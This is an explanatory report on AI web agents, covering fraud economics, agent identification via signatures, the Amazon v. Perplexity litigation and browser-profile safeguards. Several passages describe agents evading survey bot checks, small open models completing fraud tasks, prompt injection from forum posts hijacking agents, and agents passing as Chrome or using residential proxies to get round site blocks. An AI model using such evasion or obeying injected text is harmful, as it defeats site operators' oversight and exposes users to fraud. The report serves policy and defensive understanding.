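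The choice between an agent and a script depends mostly on how often the same job repeats. Suppose, for illustration, that a script for one website costs $500 to write and an agent costs 20 cents more per task than the script. The script becomes cheaper after 2,500 tasks on that website ($500 / $0.20). But if those 2,500 tasks are spread over 500 websites, the scripts would cost $250,000 to write, while using the agent would add only $500 in running costs.

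Agents are therefore cheapest for jobs that differ each time, while scripts are cheapest for many identical ones. Hiring people is better when wages are very low or when a site requires something only a person can provide.

### Will abuse rise sharply?

Small open models are the best reason to expect a sharp rise in abuse. They cost almost nothing to run, don't refuse, and let a fraudster work without writing code or hiring staff. One of them, GUI-Owl, completed 68% of the fraud tasks in a strict version of the phone test, where the agent had to match a recorded sequence of actions. Most models did much worse at tasks such as manipulating reviews and reporting a rival, which involve more complicated menus.

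Sun and colleagues conclude that such models may already be good enough for automated misuse at scale, but they didn't test them at scale. A person supervised each action in the 50 phone tasks, and no platform had to deal with thousands of agents at once. An operator sending a million scam messages would also need many accounts and have to replace those that sites closed.

Those who doubt that abuse will rise sharply can point out that existing tools already do the bulk work more cheaply. An agent that takes several minutes to make a purchase is also too slow for a ticket sale that ends in two minutes. Surveys pay for work that language models do well, so survey companies should be among the first to suffer if agents make small-scale fraud easily profitable. The low failure rate on Prolific suggests this hasn't yet happened on well-run panels.

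The most capable survey agent cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned and took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person. Zhang and colleagues' checks never caught it, but its designer was an expert who knew all the checks, and it didn't attempt to get past Google's reCAPTCHA. Six other agents, whose designers didn't know the checks, failed every time.

That loss would deter someone who is after the dollar, but not someone who wants to change the result. At $6.23 each, the 10 to 52 false answers in Westwood's election example would cost between $62 and $324, plus whatever it took to get the accounts into the panel.

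Scam messages and fraudulent requests to support staff are the abuses likely to increase most, because each victim needs slightly different text and one success can be worth far more than the agent costs. Password testing may hardly change. Fraud in paid surveys is somewhere in between, and could grow quickly if models get cheaper. If its running cost fell by 84%, the agent that escaped detection would break even. Its slowness would matter little to an operator who could run a hundred copies at once.

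## Should agents identify themselves, and can they be made to?

A website that wants to admit its customers' agents and keep out fraudsters' agents has to tell them apart, and detection can't do that reliably. By late 2026, an agent could instead identify itself with a cryptographic signature that is very hard to fake, and some of the largest agents signed at least part of their traffic. But no site can force an agent to sign, and an agent that identifies itself is easier to block.

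### Declared names and address lists

The oldest method is robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists the pages each automated visitor may read. Each rule applies to a user agent string, the name that visiting software sends with its requests. The software's operator decides whether to obey. Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean* points out that, under the robots.txt standard, the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

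A site also can't write a robots.txt rule for a specific agent if the agent's developer hasn't published a name to use in it. On 22 September 2026, Amazon was using its robots.txt file to tell 99 named agents to stay off the entire site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched two weeks earlier, wasn't on the list because Meta hadn't published a name for it that sites could use. Muse uses a cloud browser based on Chromium, the open-source software that Chrome is built on. Amazon had already blocked Muse by other means, which the company didn't explain.

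Names are also easy to fake. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) explains that any program can claim to be Chrome or Google's crawler. Some agents have an honest reason to claim to be Chrome, since a page may not display properly otherwise. Amazon's terms now require agents to add identifying text to their requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals* objects that such text proves nothing, because anyone can copy it.

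Published address lists are harder to fake. An operator such as OpenAI lists the internet addresses its agents use, and a site checks whether a visitor's address is on the list. But many agents run on rented cloud computers whose addresses pass from one customer to another, so the lists go out of date. The lists also don't cover agents that connect from their users' homes.

### How Web Bot Auth works

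Web Bot Auth identifies an agent by a signature instead of an internet address. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web requests, published as RFC 9421 in February 2024. The current draft of Web Bot Auth is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026).

Suppose the traveller's agent runs in a provider's cloud browser and is about to open the airline's booking page.

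1. The provider has created two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. It publishes the public key, which can only check signatures, on a domain it controls.
2. The provider's software chooses which parts of the request to sign. They must include the airline's domain name or the page's full address, along with the location of the public key. The software also adds the time of signing and an expiry time.
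3. The software signs these parts with the private key. The request then carries three extra headers: the signature, a list of what it covers, and the location of the public key.
4. The airline's server fetches the public key, keeps a copy for later requests and checks the signature. A company that handles the airline's traffic, such as Cloudflare or Akamai, can do this instead.
5. The airline applies its own policy. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* lists the choices as allowing, challenging, delaying or blocking the request.

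Sometimes the airline can't complete the check, for example because the provider's key page is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat that as one clue among others, not as a pass or a fail.

The signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. If it covers the airline's domain name but not the page, someone who copied the headers from a request for the timetable could attach them to a request to change a ticket. They would also need the traveller's session cookie, and would have to act before the signature expired. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*.

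If someone steals the private key, the provider can take down the matching public key. But sites that kept a copy will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh it, which could take a day with the settings in the draft's example.

### What a valid signature proves

A signature shows that someone with a key published at a particular web address signed the request. It is often described as proof of who runs an agent, but Meunier and Major state that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". The airline has to know from another source that the address belongs to a company it trusts.

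In November, Meta moved Muse's signing keys from meta.com to muse.ai, though it was still the company behind the agent. According to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, the security firm DataDome warned that sites accepting only meta.com signatures would now treat Muse as unverified.

A fraudster can also buy a domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. If a site blocks that domain, the fraudster can buy another. Signatures therefore help a site admit visitors it already trusts, but are much less useful for keeping out those it has banned.

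A valid signature doesn't show good intent either. If a forum post hijacks the traveller's agent, the provider's software will sign the attacker's requests like any others. Cloudflare has acknowledged that identity isn't enough. In October it announced that it would keep checking whether bots on its verified list obey robots.txt and slow down when a site asks them to (*Continuous accountability for Verified bots*, 2026).

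The signature also doesn't show that the traveller authorised the change or set a limit of £60. Meunier and Major leave delegation to other standards. At a World Bank webinar in November, the digital specialist Marie Eichholtzer listed what a record of authority should contain, including who granted it, who may act, what they may do and how long it lasts. With such a record, the airline could refuse to charge the traveller £75. But Eichholtzer rated the means of checking whether a specific action is within an agent's authority as still "to be built", according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*.

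### Which agents sign?

Companies already use Web Bot Auth, although it isn't a finished standard. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and began accepting signatures from verified bots that July. On 1 September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted the draft. This version expires on 5 March 2027, and the group may still change the details.

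| Agent | What it discloses |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Sign their requests |
| Agents using the browser in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for developers | Sign with Amazon's key, so the signature doesn't identify the developer |
| Google-Agent | Signs some requests, in what Google calls an experiment |
| Muse | Signed about half its requests on DataDome's network on 10 November |
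| dots, OpenAI's personal agents | OpenAI had published no name or signature for their browser by October |
| Comet | Identifies itself as ordinary Chrome, according to Amazon's complaint |
| Claude for Chrome | Looked much like its user's own browser in Fayolle and colleagues' tests |

Fullstory's *Agent Observability in the Age of Undercover AI Shoppers* lists Claude's agents among those that already identify themselves, but gives no method. This claim appears to conflict with the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, unless Anthropic has changed the extension since early 2026 or Fullstory means a different Claude product.

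Muse matters most because it made 59% of the agent requests HUMAN Security saw in October, compared with 15.9% for ChatGPT Agent. If half of Muse's requests were unsigned on HUMAN's network too, those alone would make up nearly 30% of the agent traffic there.

Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). That was about three weeks after Amazon blocked Muse. The block may have influenced Meta, but the company made no announcement, so the timing is the only evidence.

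Cloudflare and Akamai check agents' signatures for their customers. Google is more cautious, advising sites to keep checking IP addresses by default and to treat its signatures as extra evidence.

### Agents that stay silent

A voluntary scheme can't expose an agent that doesn't take part. People don't sign their requests either, so the airline learns nothing from a missing signature. Meunier and Major say explicitly that a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person, a machine or someone trying to hide.

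Signatures can even make a detector's flags less reliable. If the airline with 98,000 human sessions and 2,000 agent sessions a day uses a detector that is right 99% of the time for both groups, 33% of the flags are wrong. If 1,500 of the agent sessions then carry a signature the airline trusts, the detector has to find only the other 500. It catches 495 of them but still flags 980 human sessions, so the share of wrong flags rises to 66%.

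The airline might treat flagged sessions more harshly, reasoning that an honest agent would have signed, but in this example most of the visitors it punished would be human.

Sites have more reason to be suspicious of traffic from datacentres, because few people browse from there. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). A site could challenge unsigned browsers from such networks and let in signed ones it trusts. That would inconvenience some people who use virtual private networks but few other customers, and would give operators a good reason to sign their traffic.

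It would also give operators who don't want to sign a reason to buy household addresses.

### How a home address works against disclosure

A signature works from any internet address, so an agent behind a residential proxy could still sign its requests. But an operator who pays for a household's address usually wants the agent to pass for an ordinary customer, and a signature would identify it as an agent.

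Signing can also reduce an agent's access. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents from pages with advertisements on domains new to its network, according to *내 사이트, 내 규칙*, the Korean version of its announcement. Cloudflare can easily apply this default to an agent that signs, while an agent using an ordinary copy of Chrome and a household's address is more likely to get through. But Cloudflare also recommends that most sites admit verified agents, so an operator can't easily predict whether signing will help.

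An agent can get around a refusal by using its user's own connection instead of a stranger's. If a site blocks a dot's cloud browser, OpenAI advises the user to have the dot try the user's connected computer, according to Search Engine Journal. The site then receives the user's home internet address.

Signing is harder for agents that run on users' own computers. If a provider put its private key on every customer's laptop, someone would probably copy it. The provider could sign each request on its own servers instead, but then the browser would have to contact those servers for every request it sends.

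### Can a site ask for proof of a person?

A site's operator may care less about which software is visiting than about whether a real person is responsible for it. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real, distinct person. An organisation checks the person once and issues the credential, usually to their phone. The phone can then show a site that it holds a valid credential without giving the person's name.

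World ID, from Tools for Humanity, is one such system. The company's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, says World ID has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*.

Device-backed tokens prove less, only that a request comes from a genuine device. The maker of the phone or laptop, or a company working with it, confirms this, and the site receives a short-lived token that doesn't reveal who owns the device. A script on a rented server would struggle to get a token, but an agent on the traveller's own laptop might get one automatically because the laptop is genuine.

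Personhood credentials have a similar problem if the agent can use them without asking. The site receives valid proof that a person exists, but that person may not be present. Requiring a fingerprint or face scan each time would show that someone was present at that moment, but the agent could then carry on alone for an hour. Sada and Bryan Becker of Cloudflare make the same objection to CAPTCHAs.

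Ordinary logins are no better at revealing an agent. The password manager 1Password can fill in a password for Claude after the user approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and Claude never sees the password (Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*). The site still receives a normal login. Eichholtzer recommends that agents have their own time-limited credentials and never use a citizen's login.

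Personhood credentials could still limit abuse that depends on having many accounts. If each person can get only one credential and a site allows one account per credential, a fraudster who wants separate accounts for 1,000 agents needs credentials from 1,000 people. The advertisements offering $150 for a verified financial account suggest that some people would sell or rent out their credentials, but fake accounts would become much more expensive.

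In November, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed the Trusted Agent Delegation framework, under which a site would ask for more proof for riskier actions. The airline could ask for nothing about the user when an agent only reads the timetable. Before letting the agent change a ticket, it could ask for an identifier that lasts one session or one that stays the same across visits. For high-risk actions, it could require a government ID or a credential like World ID.

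The strictest level weakens privacy because its identifier stays the same everywhere, which could let sites combine their records about a person. Tools for Humanity would benefit if sites required credentials like its own. The framework is at an early stage, and *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the coalition behind the framework hasn't named its members.

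### The case for disclosure

When many people share one agent, a website can't tell which of them is behind a request. Cloudflare illustrates this with an imaginary assistant called Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses Ezra to guess passwords, the bank can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three. If an order is disputed, the shop can't prove which client asked for it.

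Disclosure would help a site decide whom to hold responsible. Cloudflare now lets some customers act against a single account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. It also wants agent providers to deal with abusive users when sites report them, much as email companies act on reports of spam.

Sites also pay to serve agents that may never buy anything or look at an advertisement. In October, 85% of the agent requests HUMAN saw went to product and search pages, and 1.9% went to checkout and payment pages. The figures don't compare agents with people, who also look at far more products than they buy.

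Amazon argues that an agent making purchases should "operate openly" and respect a shop's decision about whether to take part. It compares such agents to online travel agencies, which usually have airlines' agreement to sell their tickets, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. It made more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, much of which depends on people seeing sponsored products, and it has its own shopping assistant. Shopify, by contrast, lets Meta's Muse complete purchases.

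### The case against it

Meta tells users that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". This follows the principle that software acting for a person should have the same access as that person. For example, a traveller may change a flight in any browser, with a screen reader, or with a friend at the keyboard, without the airline having to approve the friend.

This argument is convincing when one agent changes one flight, but weaker when an agent does something no person could, such as checking a thousand fares at once. A site can limit requests from each account without knowing whether a person or an agent is making them, but that doesn't help with public pages, where visitors have no account.

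Agent makers also have reason to fear that sites will treat a declared agent worse. Amazon's blocks and Cloudflare's new default justify that fear about access. The risk of higher prices is more speculative. Meunier and Major list serving bots different content as one use of a signature, and an airline could use the same method to show agents higher fares.

Disclosure also creates a security risk, because a hostile site that aims prompt injections at one provider's agents would no longer have to guess from fingerprints which visitors to target.

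The case for disclosure is strongest when an agent logs in or spends money, because the site may have to refund someone if things go wrong, and weakest when the agent reads a public page at a person's pace. A rule requiring disclosure only for logins and payments would give sites most of the accountability they want, while leaving people free to have software read public pages for them.

### Who decides which agents to trust?

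Anyone can publish a key and sign requests without permission. But a valid signature from an unknown domain gives a site little reason to admit the visitor, so most sites will probably rely on a list of trusted agents that someone else maintains. Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for agents, compares the signature to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many places accept it.

Cloudflare maintains one of these lists, which has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week. It also co-wrote the draft standard and sells the defences that block unlisted bots. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* describes the listing programme as both quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. Operators must apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and they can be removed if the traffic stops.

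Cloudflare also plans to ask operators for evidence that they control abusive users. Meta can employ people to do that, but someone who runs an open-source agent for their family probably can't, even if the agent never causes trouble. Akamai runs a separate programme, so Cloudflare isn't the only gatekeeper, but a small developer may have to satisfy both companies.

### What could make agents sign?

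Payment companies may have more influence than standards bodies. Visa and Mastercard built their schemes for agent payments on Web Bot Auth, so an agent has to identify itself to use them. But an agent with access to a customer's saved card can still pay through the normal checkout without identifying itself.

Governments could also require agents to identify themselves. China has announced a national standard that includes a unified identity system for AI agents, and Estonia plans to give agents digital identities, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. Such rules could bind large companies within a country's reach but would be much harder to enforce against someone running an open model at home.

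Fullstory expects every agent that deals with online retailers, banks, insurers or payment networks to identify itself by the end of 2027. Fullstory sells a tool for spotting agents that don't, so the forecast runs against its own interest. Becker is less confident that pressure alone will work, and warns that users will switch to agents that ignore the rules if sites give rule-abiding ones too little access.

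## Is it lawful to send an agent where a site does not want it?

A company whose agent works inside the user's own browser probably doesn't break US hacking law when the agent enters a site that has refused it. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, reached that conclusion in August 2026 in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. The judges did not decide whether the same is true of agents that run in the cloud, and they left sites free to enforce their terms of service.

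### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute concerns Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) said Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two sides reached terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent there anyway, in a browser that identified itself as Google Chrome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says Perplexity declined to use a name that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. After technical blocks and the letter failed to keep Comet out, Amazon sued in November 2025.

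Amazon argued that agents must identify themselves on its site and that other companies' agents had done so. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user inherits that user's permissions, according to Search Engine Journal. Perplexity also said Comet keeps Amazon logins on the user's device, and Amazon mainly wanted people to keep looking at its advertisements.

In March 2026 the district judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Comet had probably entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's authorization (Yona, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, 2026). The order covered only the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. It never took effect, because the appeals court paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law,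 *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

On 4 August three appeals judges cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains their reasoning. Comet runs on the user's computer. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

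The judges then considered whether Perplexity used the agent as a tool to enter Amazon's computers. They decided that the user had entered them, with the agent's help. The agent couldn't be the intruder either, because the statute applies to people and companies, not to tools, "however advanced". The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity get in. When a criminal statute is ambiguous, US courts are supposed to choose the reading that favours the defendant.

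On 10 September the full appeals court refused Amazon's request to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If Amazon can prove that, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on which computers contacted Amazon.

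At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). An employee who opens Amazon to test Comet is a person entering the site, so the appeals court's reasoning wouldn't necessarily protect Perplexity from that claim.

Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that by 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims. For now, no injunction keeps Comet out of the store.

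### What "without authorization" means

The federal statute in the case is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it. A company can also sue, usually by showing a loss of at least $5,000, which can include staff time spent investigating. Amazon also sued under a similar California statute, and the appeals court treated the two claims alike.

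Three earlier cases shape how courts read the CFAA, and none of them involved an AI agent.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the most helpful case for websites. Power ran a service that brought a person's social media accounts together on one page, and users gave it permission to enter their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet address, but Power switched addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had expressly refused access.

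In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer used his valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use that database, even though his purpose was forbidden. The Court described access as a gate that is either up or down, but left open in a footnote whether only a technical barrier can close the gate or whether a written policy can too.

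In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had copied LinkedIn profiles that were visible without a login, even after LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block it. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the CFAA probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone may view, because they have no login or similar gate. An agent that reads the airline's public timetable therefore faces much less legal risk than one that opens the traveller's account.

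### Can a user's permission override a site's refusal?

*Power Ventures* suggests that sending an agent where a site does not want it is unlawful, at least when the company the site has refused enters the account itself. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling didn't overturn that case. The judges distinguished it because Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

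This makes the location of the browser legally important. The table applies the two decisions to the arrangements an operator might choose.

| Arrangement | Whose computer contacts the site | Likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in the user's own browser | The user's | The user accesses the site, if the agent works as Comet does |
| Agent in a provider's cloud browser | The provider's | Unsettled, but closer to *Power Ventures* if the site has refused the provider |
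| Cloud browser behind a residential proxy | A household's device, relaying the provider's traffic | Unsettled, and the proxy gives the provider no extra permission |

Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their tools visit. A company that offers a cloud browser can't follow that advice. Meta's Muse uses one, so Meta couldn't simply repeat Perplexity's defence, although it could argue that its users control the browser. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that courts could also reach a different result for agents with more autonomy.

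It is odd that so much depends on where the browser runs, since the traveller gives the same instruction and the airline receives the same ticket change whether it is on a laptop in Manchester or a server in Virginia. In an earlier post, *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, McCarthy complained that the district court hadn't considered whether an agent is more like a browser or like a human assistant using a borrowed login. The appeals court treated the agent as a tool, like a browser, and decided the case without saying how much authority a user can delegate.

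Courts elsewhere in the US don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had broken the CFAA by inducing other companies to access the part of Ryanair's website behind a login. The judge set the verdict aside in January 2025 because Ryanair hadn't proved the required $5,000 loss. Still, the jury had held a company responsible for access by others, which is close to what Amazon wanted the Ninth Circuit to do.

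The August ruling also doesn't establish that the user is authorised. If the traveller is the one entering the airline's computers, the airline could tell them directly to stop using an agent and then argue that any later visit with one is unauthorised. The traveller has a good answer under *Van Buren*, because the account still works and the airline objects only to how they use it. That answer would be much weaker if the airline had closed the account and the agent got into it another way.

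### Getting round an address block

The judges in *Power Ventures* said in a footnote that switching to a new internet address doesn't by itself break the CFAA. They reasoned that a blocked visitor may not know about the block, or may assume that someone else sharing the address caused it. A family whose television has been relaying a stranger's traffic could be in that position.

An operator who buys household addresses after receiving a written refusal can't claim not to know that the site objects. In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), a California district court held that 3Taps acted without authorization when it used different addresses and proxies to keep copying advertisements after Craigslist had sent it a letter and blocked it. The advertisements were public, so *hiQ* casts doubt on that result today. For pages behind a login, changing addresses after a refusal would still be strong evidence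 that the operator knew it was unwelcome.

The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, points to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. He thinks courts may now examine how much an agent's provider helps its users, and treat the provider as the responsible party if it does too much. A company that supplies both a cloud browser and a stranger's home internet address does considerably more than Perplexity did, on the facts before the appeals court.

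### Breach of the terms of service

A site can object to an agent under contract law even if nobody has broken a hacking statute. The appeals court noted that its ruling doesn't affect Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms. Amazon used that power in September, when it began showing customers who sent Muse to the store a notice that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had accepted. Constantin reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta declined.

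The site's contract is with its customer, so it is of limited use against the agent's provider. The airline could sue the traveller for breaching a ban on agents, but it would have to prove its losses, and one flight change probably caused none. Closing the account is quicker and could hurt the traveller more, especially if the account holds loyalty points.

A site might instead sue the provider for tortious interference, claiming that the provider knowingly caused customers to break their contracts with the site. It could also claim trespass to chattels, meaning interference with its property, in this case its servers. In California, under *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the site would have to show that the visits damaged or impaired its computers. Millions of automated visits might do that, but one errand wouldn't. Wilson Sonsini lists both claims among those the appeals court left open.

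Terms are harder to enforce against someone who never accepted them. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that Meta's terms didn't prohibit the proxy company Bright Data from copying public pages while logged out. But after hiQ's success on the CFAA, the district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

### Suits against scraping companies

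Reddit and Google have used a different statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), against companies that disguise automated visits. The DMCA prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Getting past a defence can therefore be enough to violate the DMCA, whereas under the CFAA it is at most evidence that access was unauthorised.

In October 2025, Reddit filed suit in New York against Perplexity, the search-scraping company SerpApi, Oxylabs and another proxy business. It alleged that SerpApi and the proxy businesses had got past Google's defences to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results, and that Perplexity had used such data. That December, Google sued SerpApi over the same kind of circumvention.

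Oxylabs asked the New York court to remove it from Reddit's suit, and the judge largely refused. Koenig (2026), in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*, reported on 3 December that neither the company's legitimate services nor its base in Lithuania was a reason to excuse it. As with Amazon's iPhone claims, Reddit still has to prove its allegations, but the decision suggests that a proxy company can face a suit over dishonest customers even if it also has honest ones.

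The scraping companies in these cases allegedly copied other people's posts in bulk, without acting for a user who had an account or any right to the material. The traveller's agent, by contrast, opens and changes the traveller's own booking. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about who may act in an account, while Reddit's is mainly about who may copy its content.

The DMCA could still apply to an agent that gets past a bot check, if a court decided that the check controls access to a copyrighted work. An airline would struggle to argue this about a bot check on a refund form. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so a single act would cost at most $2,500, but a million would cost at least $200 million.

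### Regulating the sale of household addresses

Google's court action against IPIDEA and the FBI's seizure of NetNut's domains both relied on existing powers. To seize a domain, US investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to connect the domain with a crime. Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at trial, so a seizure doesn't establish that the company's whole business was illegal.

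The case against 911 S5, an earlier residential proxy service, shows more clearly which crimes may be involved. In 2024 US prosecutors charged its alleged operator with computer fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They said he had spread malware through free privacy apps and sold access to infected computers with more than 19 million internet addresses. The computers' owners hadn't knowingly agreed to this, which made the computer fraud charge fairly straightforward.

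Consent makes other networks harder to prosecute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) argues that very few devices in residential proxy networks are infected with malware. If a device's owner pressed "accept" in a game, prosecutors may first have to show that the consent was invalid.

The institute, a US think tank, found in February that many people in Washington had never heard of residential proxies. After a meeting with broadband companies, security researchers and law enforcement, it suggested that policymakers look at app stores and shops, which can stop proxy software before it reaches a home. It also wanted to know which legal powers need clarifying. It hasn't proposed a specific rule.

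Governments could also require customer checks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies, defined broadly enough to include proxy services, verify the identities of foreign customers. Such a rule could make it harder for criminals to buy addresses anonymously. It would be less effective when addresses are sold through resellers, because the company running the network might check only the reseller and never learn who sent the traffic.

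A rule on household consent would have to cover more than the wording of the consent screen. Oxylabs said its supplier had faked the signals showing that owners had agreed, so a regulator might require the proxy company to confirm consent directly with the household. It could also require a working off switch and a visible indicator while the device is relaying traffic.

### Britain and the European Union

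British law may be less favourable to an agent's provider than the August ruling. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. A company whose servers control the clicks in a customer's browser might fall under that wording more easily than under the American "accesses". The Act also requires consent from someone entitled to control the access, and a court would have to decide whether that is the traveller, the airline or both.

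European contract law can also restrict automated visits. *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) concerned a website that copied flight data to compare fares. The EU's highest court held that a site's terms can limit the use of a database that neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects. National law determines whether the visitor accepted those terms.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a proxy company that relies on consent to process personal data, which can include a household's internet address, must be able to prove that the person gave that consent freely and with adequate information. The Institute for Security and Technology asks whether the EU's Digital Markets Act helps or hinders app stores that want to remove proxy code. The Act requires the largest phone platforms to allow rival app stores, so an app banned from one store may still be available in another.

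### Who may have to pay

If the agent buys a non-refundable seat for the wrong day, the traveller probably has to pay for it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did, and the airline has no reason to know that the traveller wanted a different day.

The answer is less clear if an attacker hijacks the agent and makes it send money. US rules generally protect customers against bank transfers they didn't authorise, but exclude many transfers made by a person the customer gave account access to. The traveller gave the agent access, but the attacker chose the payee. The Ninth Circuit's view that an agent is a tool and not a person might help the traveller, though the court was interpreting a different statute.

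The traveller could try to recover the money from the agent's provider by arguing that its safeguards were inadequate. The provider's terms may limit what it owes, and it could point to its warnings about prompt injection to argue that the user accepted the risk. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses such as a wasted fare.

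Providers also face claims over what they collect. On 27 November two Comet users filed a proposed class action accusing Perplexity of recording the sites they visited after they turned that tracking off. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that one of them had used the browser for online banking and medical research. The suit seeks damages for US users who turned the tracking off and did not open the AI assistant.

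A proxy company could face claims from a website its customers attacked or from a household it misled. A household that didn't know about the traffic is in a better legal position than either company, because the CFAA punishes only intentional access. But the attacked site's records contain the household's internet address, so investigators may well contact the household first.

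## Which safeguards limit the damage, and what do they cost?

The most dependable safeguards restrict what an agent can reach before it starts. A card with a £60 limit stops a £300 charge even if nobody is watching the agent, whereas an approval request works only if the traveller reads it, and people often approve things they shouldn't. These restrictions also make the agent less useful. Without access to the traveller's email, for example, it can't look up a booking reference there.

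### What users and deployers can withhold

Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, by default starts each session in an empty browser profile and discards it afterwards, according to the company's *Browser Automation*. A page that hijacks the agent therefore has no logged-in accounts to misuse, but the user has to log in again for each task that needs an account.

Hermes can instead copy the user's everyday browser profile, including its cookies. Nous Research calls this option "a consent-gated convenience, not an isolation boundary". The copy keeps the agent out of the browser window the user is working in, but the cookies still give it access to the same accounts.

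A separate profile with only a few logins is a reasonable compromise. H Company's *Bring your own browser profile* tells customers to log in to the sites the agent needs in a new copy of Chrome, and warns them not to upload their personal Chrome folder. By default, the company's software discards changes the agent makes to a saved profile, so a bad session can't affect the next one through the browser, but the saved logins eventually expire. Customers can instead choose a default profile that saves its state automatically, which is more convenient but removes that protection.

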